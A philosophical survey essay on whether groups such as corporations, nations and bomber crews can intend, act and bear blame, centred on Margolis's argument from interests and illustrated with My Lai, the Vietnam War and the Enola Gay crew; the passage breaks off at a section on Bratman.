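# Whether Corporations, Bomber Crews and Other Groups Can Intend and Be to Blame, and Margolis's Argument That They Cannot

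## What it means for a group to intend, to act and to be to blame

Collective agency is the capacity, real or supposed, of a group itself to believe, intend and act, in addition to its members doing so. Collective responsibility is the responsibility, usually blame, that a group bears as a group for harm. People ordinarily take both for granted when they say that a company lied, a crew bombed a city or a nation went to war, and they resent the company or the nation much as they would resent a neighbour. In each case some human beings lied, flew or gave orders, but philosophers disagree about whether the group also acted, and about who is to blame when people do wrong together.

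Sceptics have largely set the terms of the debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), they claim that groups cannot form intentions and so cannot really act, and that groups, as distinct from their members, cannot be blameworthy. The philosopher Joseph Margolis, one of the sceptics, argued that there are no literal collective agents because only individual human beings have interests. Defenders answer that some groups, such as companies and courts, meet all the requirements for being an agent, though whether they do depends a good deal on what those requirements are.

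### Intentions and agents

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) treats intention as one notion with three forms. A person can intend to do something later, as when a reviewer who hasn't opened the book intends to write a review next week. A person can also act with an intention, as when a typist types with the intention of finishing a sentence, or do something intentionally rather than by accident. Philosophers dispute which form is basic, but most now take an intention to be a state of mind that guides what a person does. It differs from even a very strong desire because someone who intends to do a thing has committed themselves to doing it.

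Intending a harm also differs from foreseeing it, a distinction that matters for people who drop bombs. Suppose a man's job is to pump water into the cistern of a house, and he goes on pumping after he learns that the water is poisonous. He wants his wages and has no wish to hurt anyone. On the encyclopedia's account, he poisons the household intentionally, though he never intended the harm.

Philosophers also use "intentional" in a wider sense, for any state of mind that is about something. A belief that it is raining, a desire for rain and an intention to stay indoors are all intentional states. So the question of whether groups have intentional states covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions.

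An agent is a being with the capacity to act. On the standard view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, action depends on intention. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar has still done something in alerting the burglar, because turning on the light was intentional. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, gives a definition that suits groups as well as people. An intentional agent is a system that has

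- beliefs about what its surroundings are like,
- desires or goals about what it would like to achieve there, and
- a capacity to act so as to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

Cats and dogs easily count as agents. A thermostat arguably does too, in a trivial way, and List accepts this. A group agent is then a collection of people whose contributions are organised so that the collection has beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on them.

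List relies on functionalism to explain how a group without a brain could have beliefs. On this view, a state is a belief because of what it does, so any state that represents the surroundings and guides action accordingly counts as one. In a company, it might be a sales forecast that the board has adopted and every department now plans around.

Philosophers disagree about when anything has beliefs. Daniel Dennett holds that we are right to ascribe beliefs and desires to something when doing so predicts its behaviour well, and many companies pass that test. Most supporters of the standard view of action also require the right internal states, with the right contents. Matthew Baddorf requires consciousness, which he thinks groups lack. List's definition of an agent does not require consciousness and leaves open what moral standing an agent has, so someone can agree with List that a company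 is an agent and still think that very little follows from this.

The definition rules some groups out. The people who happen to be in Times Square at noon have no common goals and no way of settling on any. A stampede has terrible effects, but the best explanation of it is that many frightened individuals got in one another's way. List also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a group is an agent, whereas we presume that a human being is one and give up that presumption only after persistent, global irrationality.

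### Four things "the group did it" can mean

Sentences about groups look much alike on the page and can report very different things.

- "The crew ate at six." Each member ate. Linguists and philosophers call this the distributive reading, because the verb applies to the members one by one.
- "The crew surrounded the house." No single member surrounded anything. This is the collective reading: the verb is true of the members only together.
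- "The bank raised its mortgage rate." The subject is an organisation, and most of the people who work there had no hand in the decision.
- "The town held its breath." This is a figure of speech for many people being anxious.

Some sentences allow both of the first two readings. "They lifted a piano" may mean that each of them lifted one or that they heaved a single piano together. Ludwig (2017), in *Actions and Events in Plural Discourse*, traces the difference to the order of two logical operators, "for every" and "there is". Let *x* range over the people in question and *e* over events. In simplified form:

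- Distributive: ∀*x* ∃*e* (*e* is a lifting of a piano, and *x* is an agent of *e*). For every person there is a lifting which that person did.
- Collective: ∃*e* ∀*x* (*e* is a lifting of a piano, and *x* is an agent of *e*). There is one lifting, and every person had a hand in it.

Ludwig adds that no one other than the person or people named can be an agent of the event. If Brutus builds the front half of a boat and Cassius builds the back half, neither can say "I built a boat", but they can say "we built a boat".

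The formula for the collective reading refers to people and an event, but not to the group as a further agent that did the lifting. Ludwig thinks this is right, because two people who stand chatting can block a doorway together without meaning to, and it would be odd if that created a new agent. He also argues from grammar that "They carried the piano upstairs and got a cookie as a reward" naturally means that they carried it jointly and got a cookie each. If "they" named a single group agent, that agent would have to get the cookie, and the sentence couldn't have its natural meaning.

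A predicate that is true of people only collectively doesn't by itself show that they form a collective agent. McKay (2006) gives the example "are fifty in number", which can be true of some people without being true of any one of them, and nobody would conclude that there is an extra being who is fifty in number. This undermines a popular argument for collective agents. Peter French, one of the best-known defenders of corporate responsibility, pointed out that predicates such as "disbanded", "lost the football game" and "elected a president" can be true only of collectives, and he thought individualists would be unable to explain them.

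The doorway also shows that people can do something together without performing a joint action, which is something several people do together on purpose. Matching individual purposes are not enough either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), two people each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and each may know of the other's plan, but that doesn't mean they intend to visit it together. Theories of shared intention are attempts to identify what else is needed.

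The sentence about the bank is the hard one. David Cooper argued in 1968 that a statement about a club or a nation does not entail statements about particular people, since the club can exist with quite different members. That seems right, and it shows that "the bank" is not shorthand for a list of names. But it does not show that the bank has intentions, since a river also survives a complete change of water and has none. Ludwig thinks that institutions need no special treatment, because membership of a bank or a court is a status that people confer and that different individuals hold at different times.

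Anthony Quinton went further and treated all talk of group minds as a figure of speech. In his example, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it. List agrees with this account for opinion polls and electorates but denies that it works for a court or a company.

### Crowds and organisations

French's own case rests on a distinction between two kinds of group. An aggregate is "merely a collection of people". The bystanders at a road accident are an aggregate, and so are all the veterans of the Korean War, who have a characteristic in common but no way of deciding anything. A conglomerate is an organisation whose identity goes beyond the identities of the people in it at any one time, such as a university or a government department. French looks for three things in it: procedures for choosing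 a course of action, standards of conduct that it enforces on its members, and defined roles that give their holders certain powers. (His theory of how such procedures turn the acts of employees into the decision of a company belongs with the ferry disaster below.)

The line between aggregates and conglomerates is blurry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* puts clubs, teams and local charities near the border, because their intentions may only express what the members individually want. Larry May adds the "putative group", an aggregate with enough leadership and solidarity to become a conglomerate if it tried.

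### Causing harm, being liable and being to blame

"Responsible", like "did", has several senses. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, illustrates three of them with a party guest who knocks over a vase and shatters it. The guest is causally responsible for the damage, as a weather system is for a humid week. If the guest did it on purpose, a court may also hold the guest legally responsible, or liable, and order payment for the vase. The host and the other guests may also judge the guest morally responsible, which means thinking it appropriate to resent the guest. Tognazzini also lists role responsibility, the duties that come with a position, such as a parent's duty to look after a child. Neglecting these duties can make someone responsible in the other three senses.

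Someone can be legally liable for harm without being morally to blame for it. Parents may have to pay for damage that their young children do, even if the parents did nothing wrong. This is vicarious liability, liability for someone else's fault, and it can extend to groups. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the US Navy has sometimes cancelled shore leave for every enlisted sailor on a ship because a few of them misbehaved. The sailors who behaved well lose their leave too, but no one need think worse of them. Similarly, a court can fine a company without showing that the company is morally to blame.

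Public anger at a company does not show that the company is morally responsible either. On a view that descends from P. F. Strawson, and that Tognazzini calls perhaps the most common, to be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. People plainly resent companies, and Deborah Tollefsen has argued that we cannot explain this away as misdirected anger at individual employees. A sceptic can accept that people resent companies themselves and still say that the resentment is not fitting.

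### Moral agents, moral patients and interests

A moral agent is someone who can do wrong and deserve blame for it, and a moral patient is someone whom others can wrong. Most adults are both. Babies are only moral patients, because they can't do wrong. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, puts animals in the same position. No one can reason with a dog about its duties or sensibly accuse it of a moral failure, but we ought to treat it decently for its own sake.

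A moral patient, unlike a mere thing, can be owed something for its own sake. Lovett and Riedener point out in *Group agents and moral status* that a person can have a duty to return a hat without owing anything to the hat. Feinberg explains the difference by interests, which a being has when things can go well or badly for it. The Taj Mahal would decay if its custodians neglected it, and people would lose something precious, but the building itself has no interest in being preserved. Feinberg says this is because interests somehow consist of wishes, urges, aims and the like, which he calls a "conative life", and the building has none.

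It is unclear whether an organisation has interests in this sense. Feinberg counts unconscious aims and goals as part of a conative life, and on List's definition a group agent has goals. But nothing seems to feel good or bad to a bank. Lovett and Riedener assume that organisations are agents but conclude that they can make no moral claims on us. On their view, when we break a promise to a university, the people with a complaint are its members. Margolis instead infers that organisations lack agency because they lack interests, and that inference needs a separate argument.

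### Two kinds of individualism

Individualism about groups comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. One, methodological individualism, holds that facts about individual people can, at least in principle, explain everything that groups do. John Stuart Mill held a version of it in the 1840s, when he treated society as an aggregate of human minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018), Émile Durkheim rejected it half a century later because he held that social facts constrain individuals and are autonomous of them. Max Weber sided with the individualists and argued that collective responsibility makes no sense because groups cannot think or form intentions.

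Normative individualism holds that we should blame only individuals, and only for what they themselves did. In 1948, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it condemns people for conduct that was not theirs. R. S. Downie argued that blame requires a faulty moral choice, and that only individuals make moral choices.

Lewis held both views, but a person can hold one without the other. An economist might think that the best explanation of a price war treats each firm as a single agent with goals, and still insist that only managers can deserve blame. Some clans in harsh country, where survival depends on sticking together, accept that the whole clan must answer for one member's wrongdoing. Conversely, an observer could explain everything such a clan does by its members' beliefs and wishes, and still see nothing wrong with the custom.

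### Is the group an agent, and where does the blame fall?

These two questions arise in every case from a bomber crew to a ferry company, and answering one does not settle the other. Virginia Held imagined three strangers who come upon a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding from the leg. He needs a tourniquet, but the three cannot agree on what to do first, so they do nothing. They are a clear example of an aggregate, since they have no procedure for deciding anything. Held nevertheless blames the three as a group for failing to turn themselves into a group that could act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this puzzling, since the blame seems to divide among the three individuals, leaving none for the group itself. Neither view requires the strangers to have formed a collective agent.

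Suppose that the three work for a rescue company, and that they have no tourniquet because its board voted to stop buying them. By List's definition the company may well be an agent, because it acted on its goals and on its beliefs about its costs. Jan Narveson, who holds that only individuals can literally bear full responsibility, could agree and still blame only the people who voted. French would also blame the company.

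## A nation at war: Margolis's argument against collective agents

On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed people, most of them women, children and old men, in the South Vietnamese village of My Lai. Three years later a court martial found Lieutenant William Calley, who had led a platoon there, guilty of murdering at least 22 of them. Calley said that he had followed the orders of his captain, Ernest Medina, but a second court martial acquitted Medina, and no court convicted anyone else for the killings. Calley's conviction outraged many Americans. Some thought he had done nothing wrong, and others thought he was taking the blame for the army, the government or the whole country.

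Philosophers took the complaint about scapegoating seriously. In 1972 Peter French edited a collection of essays on the massacre that starts from Calley's trial, as Nardin (1976) notes in *Philosophy and International Violence*, a review of the philosophical writing on war. Two years later Held, Morgenbesser and Nagel (1974) collected eleven more essays in *Philosophy, morality, and international affairs*. Like the protest movement, its editors believed that morality has a place in national conduct. In the same book, Margolis's "War and Ideology" comes directly before French's "Morally Blaming Whole Populations".

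Several contributors looked back to the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the Nazi leaders in 1945 and 1946. It held that only men, not abstract entities, commit crimes against international law. Although it also declared the SS and the Gestapo criminal organisations, it exempted members who had known nothing of the crimes and conscripts who had committed none, so each member's guilt still depended on what that person had known and done. Vietnam made this approach look incomplete. Calley had plainly done wrong, but the bombing of the countryside was policy, and many thousands of people had carried it out. Sanford Levinson, whom Nardin quotes, thought it better to condemn the warfare outright than to pretend that "war criminals" was a meaningful category.

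### Lewis and Cooper on blaming groups

H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility barbarous in 1948, when people were still arguing about the guilt of the German nation. He thought few things in ethics were more certain than that no one is morally responsible for what somebody else did. On this view, people become good or bad through their own choices, not those of a neighbour or fellow citizen. If guilt spread through a group, no member could avoid it by behaving well. If all members of the US Army were guilty of the My Lai massacre, Hugh Thompson would be guilty too, although he landed his helicopter between the soldiers and a group of villagers and got the villagers out.

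This is now the ordinary view in democracies. *The Guilt of Nations?* (2003), a review essay on political crimes, contrasts it with the passage in Exodus where the sins of the fathers pass to the third and fourth generations, and associates the older way of thinking with outbursts of racism and genocide. Lewis's objection is strong against anyone who would blame Thompson, but it does not apply to someone who blames the army as an institution and not Thompson.

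David Cooper defended that kind of blame in 1968. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People blame groups, and they often mean the group and not each of its members.
2. The same group could have had different members. So "the club is to blame" does not entail that this or that person is to blame.
3. Sometimes a group falls short of what people can fairly expect of such a group, although no member falls short of what they can fairly expect of a member.
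4. So the blame that a group deserves is not the sum of the blame that its members deserve, and the group may deserve some when they deserve none.

Cooper's example is a tennis club that fails for lack of team spirit. Nobody in particular was obliged to supply it, and no member did anything very wrong, but the club was a poor one and was to blame for its own failure.

A group can survive changes in its membership, but this alone cannot establish the conclusion, since a river also outlasts its water and is not an agent. Cooper therefore needs the cases in which the group falls short and its members do not, and the tennis club is a weak example. Saying that the club was to blame may only mean that something inside the club caused its failure, rather than the rent or the weather. A sceptic about collective agents can readily accept that the club was causally responsible in this sense.

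The My Lai example has the opposite weakness. People resent the army for the killings, and not merely as a cause of them. But Cooper's argument requires blameless members, and they are hard to find here. The army's own inquiry, under General William Peers, found that about thirty people, nearly all of them officers, had helped keep the killings quiet. Other officers had made the number of enemy dead a measure of success. These people fell short as individuals, so a critic can explain the resentment by pointing to them.

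### The argument from interests

Lewis objected to blaming people for what others had done. Margolis, who taught philosophy at Temple University in Philadelphia, went further and claimed that there is no group to blame, because a group isn't the sort of thing that acts. He probably made this argument in "War and Ideology." The steps below are a reconstruction, not his wording, and the examples, including bomber crews, are not necessarily his.

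1. Whatever literally intends something, does it and is responsible for it acts on interests of its own.
2. Only individual human beings have interests.
3. So no nation, company or crew literally intends anything, does anything or is responsible for anything.
4. So "the national interest" and "the company's intention" are figures of speech. Whatever truth they contain is about the interests and intentions of people.
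5. So if anyone is literally to blame for a war, individual people are.
6. Yet no individual performs the whole of a joint act such as a war or a bombing raid.

The core of Margolis's argument is valid. Let *A*(*x*) mean that *x* literally intends, acts and is responsible, *I*(*x*) that *x* has interests, and *H*(*x*) that *x* is an individual human being.

- ∀*x* (*A*(*x*) → *I*(*x*))
- ∀*x* (*I*(*x*) → *H*(*x*))
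- Therefore ∀*x* (*A*(*x*) → *H*(*x*))

The United States is not an individual human being, so it is not an agent. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the two premises.

If Feinberg is right that animals have interests, the premise that only human beings have them is false. This only slightly weakens Margolis's argument, which requires only the narrower claim that groups have no interests. That claim can be true even if animals have interests.

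The claim about figures of speech needs more explanation than the numbered steps give it. If nations have no interests, the sentence "The war is in the national interest" might simply be false, like a sentence about the present king of a republic. Anyone who treats it as a figure of speech is saying that it conveys something about people that could be true, and must then say what that is. It might mean that the war serves interests nearly all citizens share, such as not being invaded, or that it serves the people who govern, or those who own things abroad. A citizen could accept one of these claims about Vietnam and reject the others.

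### The part that ideology plays

Ideology here means the convictions that members of a society or party share about what is worth protecting and how people should live. Nardin groups Margolis's essay with one by Kai Nielsen on social science and American foreign policy, rather than with the essays of French, Held and Haskell Fain on collective responsibility. This suggests that the point about agents was a step in a larger argument about ideology.

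Margolis returned to the subject often. His *Persons and Minds* (1978) ends with a chapter called "Action and Ideology". In *Negativities* (1975), a book about death, war, punishment and other evils, he held that moral convictions have to meet standards of coherence. But conflicting convictions can meet them, because they come from different ideologies that are each coherent. A philosopher can therefore rule out incoherent views on war or abortion but can't single out one of the remaining views as correct.

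Margolis's argument gives a plausible account of what people are doing when they talk about the national interest in Vietnam. One American says that the country is defending freedom in Asia, and another says that it is fighting for an empire. Each describes a large number of people with very different interests as if they were one person with one purpose. On Margolis's view, no such person exists whose real purpose could settle the dispute. The two Americans disagree about whose interests should count and for how much, and each relies on an ideology to answer that.

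This seems right as a diagnosis of political rhetoric, but it is weaker as support for the claim that nations have no interests. People also disagree along ideological lines about what is good for a child, yet the child still has interests.

Ideology also poses a problem for the step from "groups are not agents" to "blame falls on individuals". Some clans answer as a whole for one member's wrongdoing. By the standards of *Negativities*, this practice is acceptable if it is coherent, and Lewis's horror at it would express a rival ideology. Margolis could still say that a clan is making a factual mistake if it believes that the clan itself committed the wrong. But many such communities know who did it and have a rule about who is liable. The argument from interests has no force against such a rule, so it can show at most that collective liability does not rest on collective guilt, not that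 collective liability is wrong.

### A second route to the same conclusion

Twenty years later, in *Historied Thought, Constructed World*, Margolis (1995) again denied that groups act, but on different grounds. Margolis argued that human infants become persons, or "selves", by taking in the language and practices of a society. On this view, to act in the full sense is to behave in a way that those practices have shaped, as in speaking or weaving a carpet. Margolis concluded that because only persons do this, "collective agents are fictions", or at best causes that people describe in human terms.

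Unlike many sceptics about group agents, Margolis was not a methodological individualist. He thought that only individuals perform actions, but that the meaning of an action is always collective. When a senator raises a hand to vote for war, only the senator acts. But the gesture is a vote only because of practices that no senator invented, so facts about individuals taken one at a time would never explain it.

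Margolis also distinguishes agents from causes. The historian Fernand Braudel wrote about the Mediterranean as though its geography, trade and climate were the real actors in its history. Margolis accepts that such things cause historical change but denies that they act. The same could hold for the Vietnam War. Anticommunism, the draft and the Pentagon's habits all helped cause it without making any decisions.

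The law treats a corporation as something that can act and assume responsibility, and Margolis takes the need for this convention as an admission that only individuals act. Presumably he thinks nobody would need to invent a legal person for companies if they were already agents. But legal personhood is a convention for human beings too. Legislatures decide at what age someone can sign a contract, and for centuries many of them denied legal personhood to slaves, who were agents all along. So the existence of a legal status doesn't settle what the thing that has it can do.

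Margolis and List disagree partly about the word "agent". A cat is an agent by List's definition. Margolis holds that people may describe animals, machines, corporations and infants who cannot yet speak as agents by analogy with persons. His own sense of the word is much more demanding and includes responsibility. So List could agree that a company is not an agent in Margolis's sense, and Margolis could agree that it has something like goals in List's. They would still disagree about whether a company can be to blame, which the definitions do not settle.

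Margolis concedes more in *Three Paradoxes of Personhood*, a set of lectures he wrote in about 2016. He says that societies, peoples and nations begin as fictions but become "actual" as people go on speaking and acting in terms of them. He still holds that speech, considered as an action, belongs primarily to individuals. A nation could then be real, as a language is, without being something that acts.

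This halfway position is hard to hold, because Margolis tells a similar story about persons. *Three Paradoxes of Personhood* describes a child's "I" as at first little more than a grammatical device, which becomes a real self as the child learns to speak of its own experience. If that fiction can become an agent, Margolis has to explain why a nation can't. His best answer is that the child had sensations and urges before it had a word for itself, so the word already had somebody to refer to. A nation's citizens have feelings, but the nation itself felt nothing before they began to talk about it. This answer brings Margolis back to something like an appeal to interests, which Feinberg also traced to wishes, urges and aims.

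### Interests or only goals?

In a March 1965 memorandum, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, assigned percentages to American aims in Vietnam. Avoiding a humiliating defeat was 70 per cent, keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands was 20 per cent, and letting its people enjoy a better and freer way of life was 10 per cent. The list is useful because it mixes two meanings of "interest".

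An interest may be a goal, something an agent tries to bring about, such as keeping territory out of Chinese hands. Agents clearly need interests in this sense, and List's definition requires them. But a government seems able to have goals. It can adopt an aim, assign money and troops to it, and change course when the plan fails, none of which requires it to feel anything. Margolis would have to show that these goals belong only to McNaughton and his colleagues.

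An interest can also be a stake in how things turn out, which is Feinberg's sense of the word. Humiliation involves an interest of this kind. Lyndon Johnson could feel humiliated, and so could millions of citizens, but it is much less clear that defeat would also have been painful for the United States itself. It is therefore plausible that groups lack interests of their own in this sense. (Whether companies have them is discussed with the case of Mitsubishi's apology.) But the other premise, that anything that acts must have interests, is now in doubt, because it isn't clear why an agent must have a stake in the outcome.

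So each premise is plausible in a different sense of "interest", but the argument needs both to be true in the same sense. Unless Margolis can defend the claim that agents need a stake of their own, the argument relies on an ambiguity.

Ordinary cases give that claim little support. An executor who carries out a dead stranger's will may gain nothing by it and not care how it goes, yet still acts intentionally. The executor has interests, but they don't explain the action. Margolis could retreat to the weaker thesis that an agent must have some interests, whether or not it acts on them. That may be true, but it is no longer obvious why, since the agent's interests need not explain what it does.

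Margolis's argument looks stronger if the premise is about blame. To blame someone is usually to want them to feel the wrong they did, and to punish them is to make things go worse for them. Neither seems possible with something that has no stake in anything. A government can pay reparations, but only taxpayers feel the loss. On this version, groups may well have intentions and act on them, yet still not be fitting objects of blame. This conclusion is serious, but it gives up the claim that there are no literal collective agents.

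The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes the same disagreement. Some people deny that nations and companies are moral agents because these groups have no inner life of their own, and others answer that moral agency doesn't require one. The encyclopedia suggests that people disagree partly because they apply different standards of moral agency.

The lack of interests directly supports a simpler conclusion, that nobody can wrong a group. Lovett and Riedener draw it while assuming that groups are agents. Getting from there to Margolis's position requires the principle that whatever can do wrong can also be wronged. Every adult human being can be wronged and has a body, but it would take an argument to show that either feature is essential to doing wrong. One possible argument is that morality is a relationship between parties who can make claims on each other, so something that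 can make no claims has no place in it. But babies have claims on adults and owe nothing in return, so moral relations can evidently be one-sided. The sceptic then has to explain why a group could not owe things to others without having claims on them.

Marion Smiley also attacks the premise. In *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs* she argues that the demand for group intentions comes from a distinctly Kantian notion of moral responsibility, and that a different notion suits corporations, clubs and nation states. If she is right, whether the United States intended anything in Vietnam matters less than both sides suppose. The difficulty for any such proposal is to show that this other notion amounts to more than liability, since Margolis never had reason to deny that groups can be liable.

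Scepticism about group agents doesn't have to rest on interests. Ludwig argues that there is no theoretical reason to postulate a responsible agent beyond the individual members of a corporation. More recently, Strudler has criticised a series of attempts to locate moral agency in the corporation, and he is deeply sceptical of both corporate moral agency and punishing corporations. So if Margolis's premise about interests failed, his conclusion would need other support, which he and others have tried to give it.

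### When no one does the whole thing

The last of the numbered steps, that no individual performs the whole of a joint act, does not follow from the earlier ones. It is an observation about wars, and it seems to pose a problem for everyone who wants to blame individuals, because if no one fought the Vietnam War single-handed, it is unclear who is to blame for it.

The question is less difficult than it seems. If two people hold a man under water until he drowns, each is guilty of a whole murder, even though neither did it alone. Each person's share of the blame does not have to shrink as more people take part. Ludwig's example of the boat-builders illustrates a related point about action, since two people can build a boat together without there being a third builder.

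How we count acts also affects whom we find responsible. Margolis asks, "Where, for instance, does an action begin and end? or a war?" and answers that nothing physical fixes the boundaries. People draw them by interpretation, and lawyers may draw them differently from historians. My Lai was both one massacre and several hundred killings, most of them committed by individual soldiers. If we describe it only as one event, we will find that no individual did it, but if we only list the shootings, we will miss the orders, the plan and the silence afterwards, which were the acts of other individuals.

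The difficulty would count against Margolis if some wrong deserved more blame than all the individuals involved could bear between them. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. My Lai is not a convincing example, since individual wrongdoing was more than enough to account for the blame, and the courts failed to punish most of it. A raid by hundreds of aircraft, in which no one crew made a difference, is a harder case, and it needs rules for sharing out blame that belong in the discussion of the bombing of Dresden. Even if individual blame did fall short, that would not settle the question. A sceptic can say that some of the harm in a war is like the harm done by an earthquake, for which nobody is to blame, however much the survivors want somebody to answer for it.

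French's position gives the survivors more. He calls the people who live in a country an aggregate, and to blame an aggregate is to blame its members. Read that way, "The Americans are to blame for Vietnam" condemns the people who marched against the war along with those who ran it, and Lewis was right to object. But the United States is also what French calls a conglomerate, and blaming a conglomerate does not by itself imply anything about any one citizen. So French can blame the country for the war and excuse the marchers.

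Margolis would question whether the conglomerate did anything. In August 1964 the House of Representatives voted 416 to 0, and the Senate 88 to 2, for the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which authorised President Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia. French can say that under the Constitution those votes were a decision of the United States. Margolis can say that 504 legislators acted, that shared practices gave their votes a meaning, and that when we say "the United States decided" we report that meaning without adding another agent. They can agree on everything that happened in the two chambers and still disagree about whether a rule that makes some people's votes count as the nation's decision also makes the nation an agent.

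The votes on Tonkin are a poor test of whether a group's intentions can differ from its members', because nearly every legislator wanted what Congress decided. A better test would be a group whose decision differed from what its members thought. French's case would be much stronger if such groups exist, and voting committees may be examples.

Jan Narveson took Margolis's side a generation later. In *Collective responsibility* (2002), he holds that only individuals bear responsibility, and that wars and genocides are aggregations of what individuals do. Belonging to a group may influence how individuals behave, and they may try to promote its interests, but the group has no agency of its own. He adds an argument from justice, which can be set out as follows.

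- Suppose that a crime is irreducibly collective, so that the guilt belongs to the group and no part of it to any member.
- Then there is no just way to distribute blame or punishment among the members, since none of them has a share.
- But any punishment of the group will fall on its members.
- So the idea of irreducible collective guilt is untenable.

The argument identifies a real danger. A government that fines a defeated nation takes money from people who opposed the war and from children born after it. But the argument shows only that collective guilt would be a bad basis for punishing people, not that there is no such guilt. French can accept the first two steps and still decline to punish anyone because of the group's guilt alone. He can also say that individuals bear guilt of their own, so blaming the United States does not reduce what Calley deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of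 Philosophy treats how to distribute a group's responsibility among its members as a separate controversy from whether the group has any.

Narveson's other demand is harder to evade. He says that a moral statement about a group must in the end translate into requirements on particular persons. If the United States ought to have left Vietnam, then somebody ought to have signed an order, because no soldier would have come home if the duty to act had fallen on nobody. Defenders of collective responsibility should probably concede this. The concession weakens their position less than it seems to, because a person can have a duty to put right something they did not do. Richard Nixon had not started the war when he took office in January 1969, but if the country had a duty to end it, he was the one who had to act. Narveson can explain this without blaming the nation, since he can say that Johnson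 and his advisers did the wrong and that Nixon took on the duty to repair it when he became president. To show that the nation itself was guilty, French would need a wrong that could not already be attributed to individuals like Johnson.

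## The crew of the Enola Gay: what people share when they act together

The crew of the Enola Gay is a simpler case than a nation at war because it was small, its members worked inside one aircraft, and historians know roughly what each man did. Margolis observes that no individual performs the whole of a joint act. This was plainly true of the men who bombed Hiroshima, but they still bombed it together and on purpose. Philosophers disagree about what people must share to act together on purpose, and about whether the crew was itself an agent in addition to the men in it.

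### Who did what, and who knew

On 6 August 1945 an American B-29 bomber, the Enola Gay, dropped an atomic bomb on the Japanese city of Hiroshima. The bomb killed about 80,000 people instantly, by Correll's estimate (*Atomic Mission*, 2010), and tens of thousands more died over the following days and weeks (Kuznick, *Defending the Indefensible*, 2008). Twelve men were aboard the plane, and the table shows what eight of them did and knew.

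| Man | Job | Part in the flight | What he knew before take-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Tibbets | pilot and commander | flew the plane and turned it away after the drop | that the bomb was atomic |
| William Parsons | weaponeer | armed the bomb in the air | that the bomb was atomic |
| Morris Jeppson | assistant weaponeer | helped Parsons, and later changed the plugs that made the bomb live | uncertain |
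| Theodore Van Kirk | navigator | got the plane to the target 17 seconds late | later said he had worked it out |
| Thomas Ferebee | bombardier | aimed the bomb and set its release | accounts differ |
| Jacob Beser | radar countermeasures officer | slept for part of the way | later said he had worked it out |
| Joe Stiborik | radar operator | helped on the final approach | thought it was an extra-large ordinary bomb |
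| George Caron | tail gunner | met no attackers, and watched the explosion | had not been told, but guessed during the flight |

According to the crew list that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, the other four were copilot Robert Lewis, flight engineer Wyatt Duzenbury, assistant flight engineer Robert Shumard, and radio operator Richard Nelson.

Everyone who took off knew that the plan was to destroy much of a city. Two days before the flight, Parsons told the crews that the bomb would probably wipe out almost everything within about three miles. They also learned that its force would equal 20,000 tons of TNT, although the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, records that the briefings still withheld its exact nature. Kuznick holds that only Parsons and Tibbets knew for certain before take-off that the bomb was atomic. A first-person account in Spartacus Educational's *Paul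 Tibbets*, evidently by Parsons, adds Ferebee. Both leave out Jeppson, which is puzzling because he belonged to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

The crew didn't yet know which city they would bomb. Hiroshima was the first choice, with Kokura and Nagasaki in reserve. Tibbets was to choose using reports from weather planes, and to bring the bomb back if cloud hid all three. The report that decided it came about an hour before the drop. By then Tibbets had also explained the bomb. Caron asked him whether they were splitting atoms, and Tibbets said they were. In an interview reprinted in The Mighty Ninth's *About Paul Tibbets*, Tibbets recalled going forward to tell the navigator, the bombardier and the flight engineer in turn, and seeing no change in their faces.

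Tibbets and Ferebee shared even the release of the bomb. Ninety seconds before the drop, Tibbets took his hands off the controls and left the plane to Ferebee, whose bombsight steered it through the autopilot. Thirty seconds later, Ferebee flipped a switch that set the bomb to drop automatically.

Duzenbury nearly stopped the bombing by accident. Before take-off he found two containers in the bomb bay and meant to remove them. Nobody had told him that they held the tools and explosive charge Parsons needed to arm the bomb. According to Correll, the lights of a film crew distracted him and he never went back.

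### Searle: "we intend"

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1990 that acting together differs from acting side by side in what the participants intend. In one of his cases, it starts to rain and people scattered about a park all run to the same shelter. In the other, a troupe of dancers makes exactly the same movements because the choreography requires them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains, each person running from the rain has only the intention "I am running to the shelter". Each dancer has that intention too, but it derives from another, which the dancer would express with "we".

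Searle calls this a collective intention, or we-intention, and thinks we can't define it in terms of individual intentions. He imagines business school graduates who have learned from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits everyone. Each sets out to get rich and thereby do their part in helping humanity, and each believes the others will do the same. They have individual intentions and beliefs about one another, but they aren't acting together as the dancers are. If we add that each intends to do their part *in a joint activity*, we assume what we wanted to explain.

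On this account, Ferebee adjusted the bombsight and Van Kirk corrected the course, each as part of what he thought of as "we are bombing the city". Beser had the same intention even while he was asleep, because people keep their intentions when they sleep. Each we-intention is a state of one man's mind, and Searle does not posit a group mind that has it on everyone's behalf.

But one man could have such an intention alone. Someone may think "we are pushing this car" when the other person is only stretching against it, or isn't there at all. Searle accepts this, but he doesn't explain how people's intentions have to fit together to be shared. If Tibbets had thought "we are bombing Hiroshima" while Ferebee thought "we are bombing Kokura", each would have had a we-intention without the two sharing one. A defender can reply that Searle was describing a participant's state of mind, and that the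 fit is a further condition, which somebody else can supply. That is fair, but the further condition then covers most of what made these men a crew, including the briefings, the timetable and the handover of the controls.

### Bratman: plans that mesh

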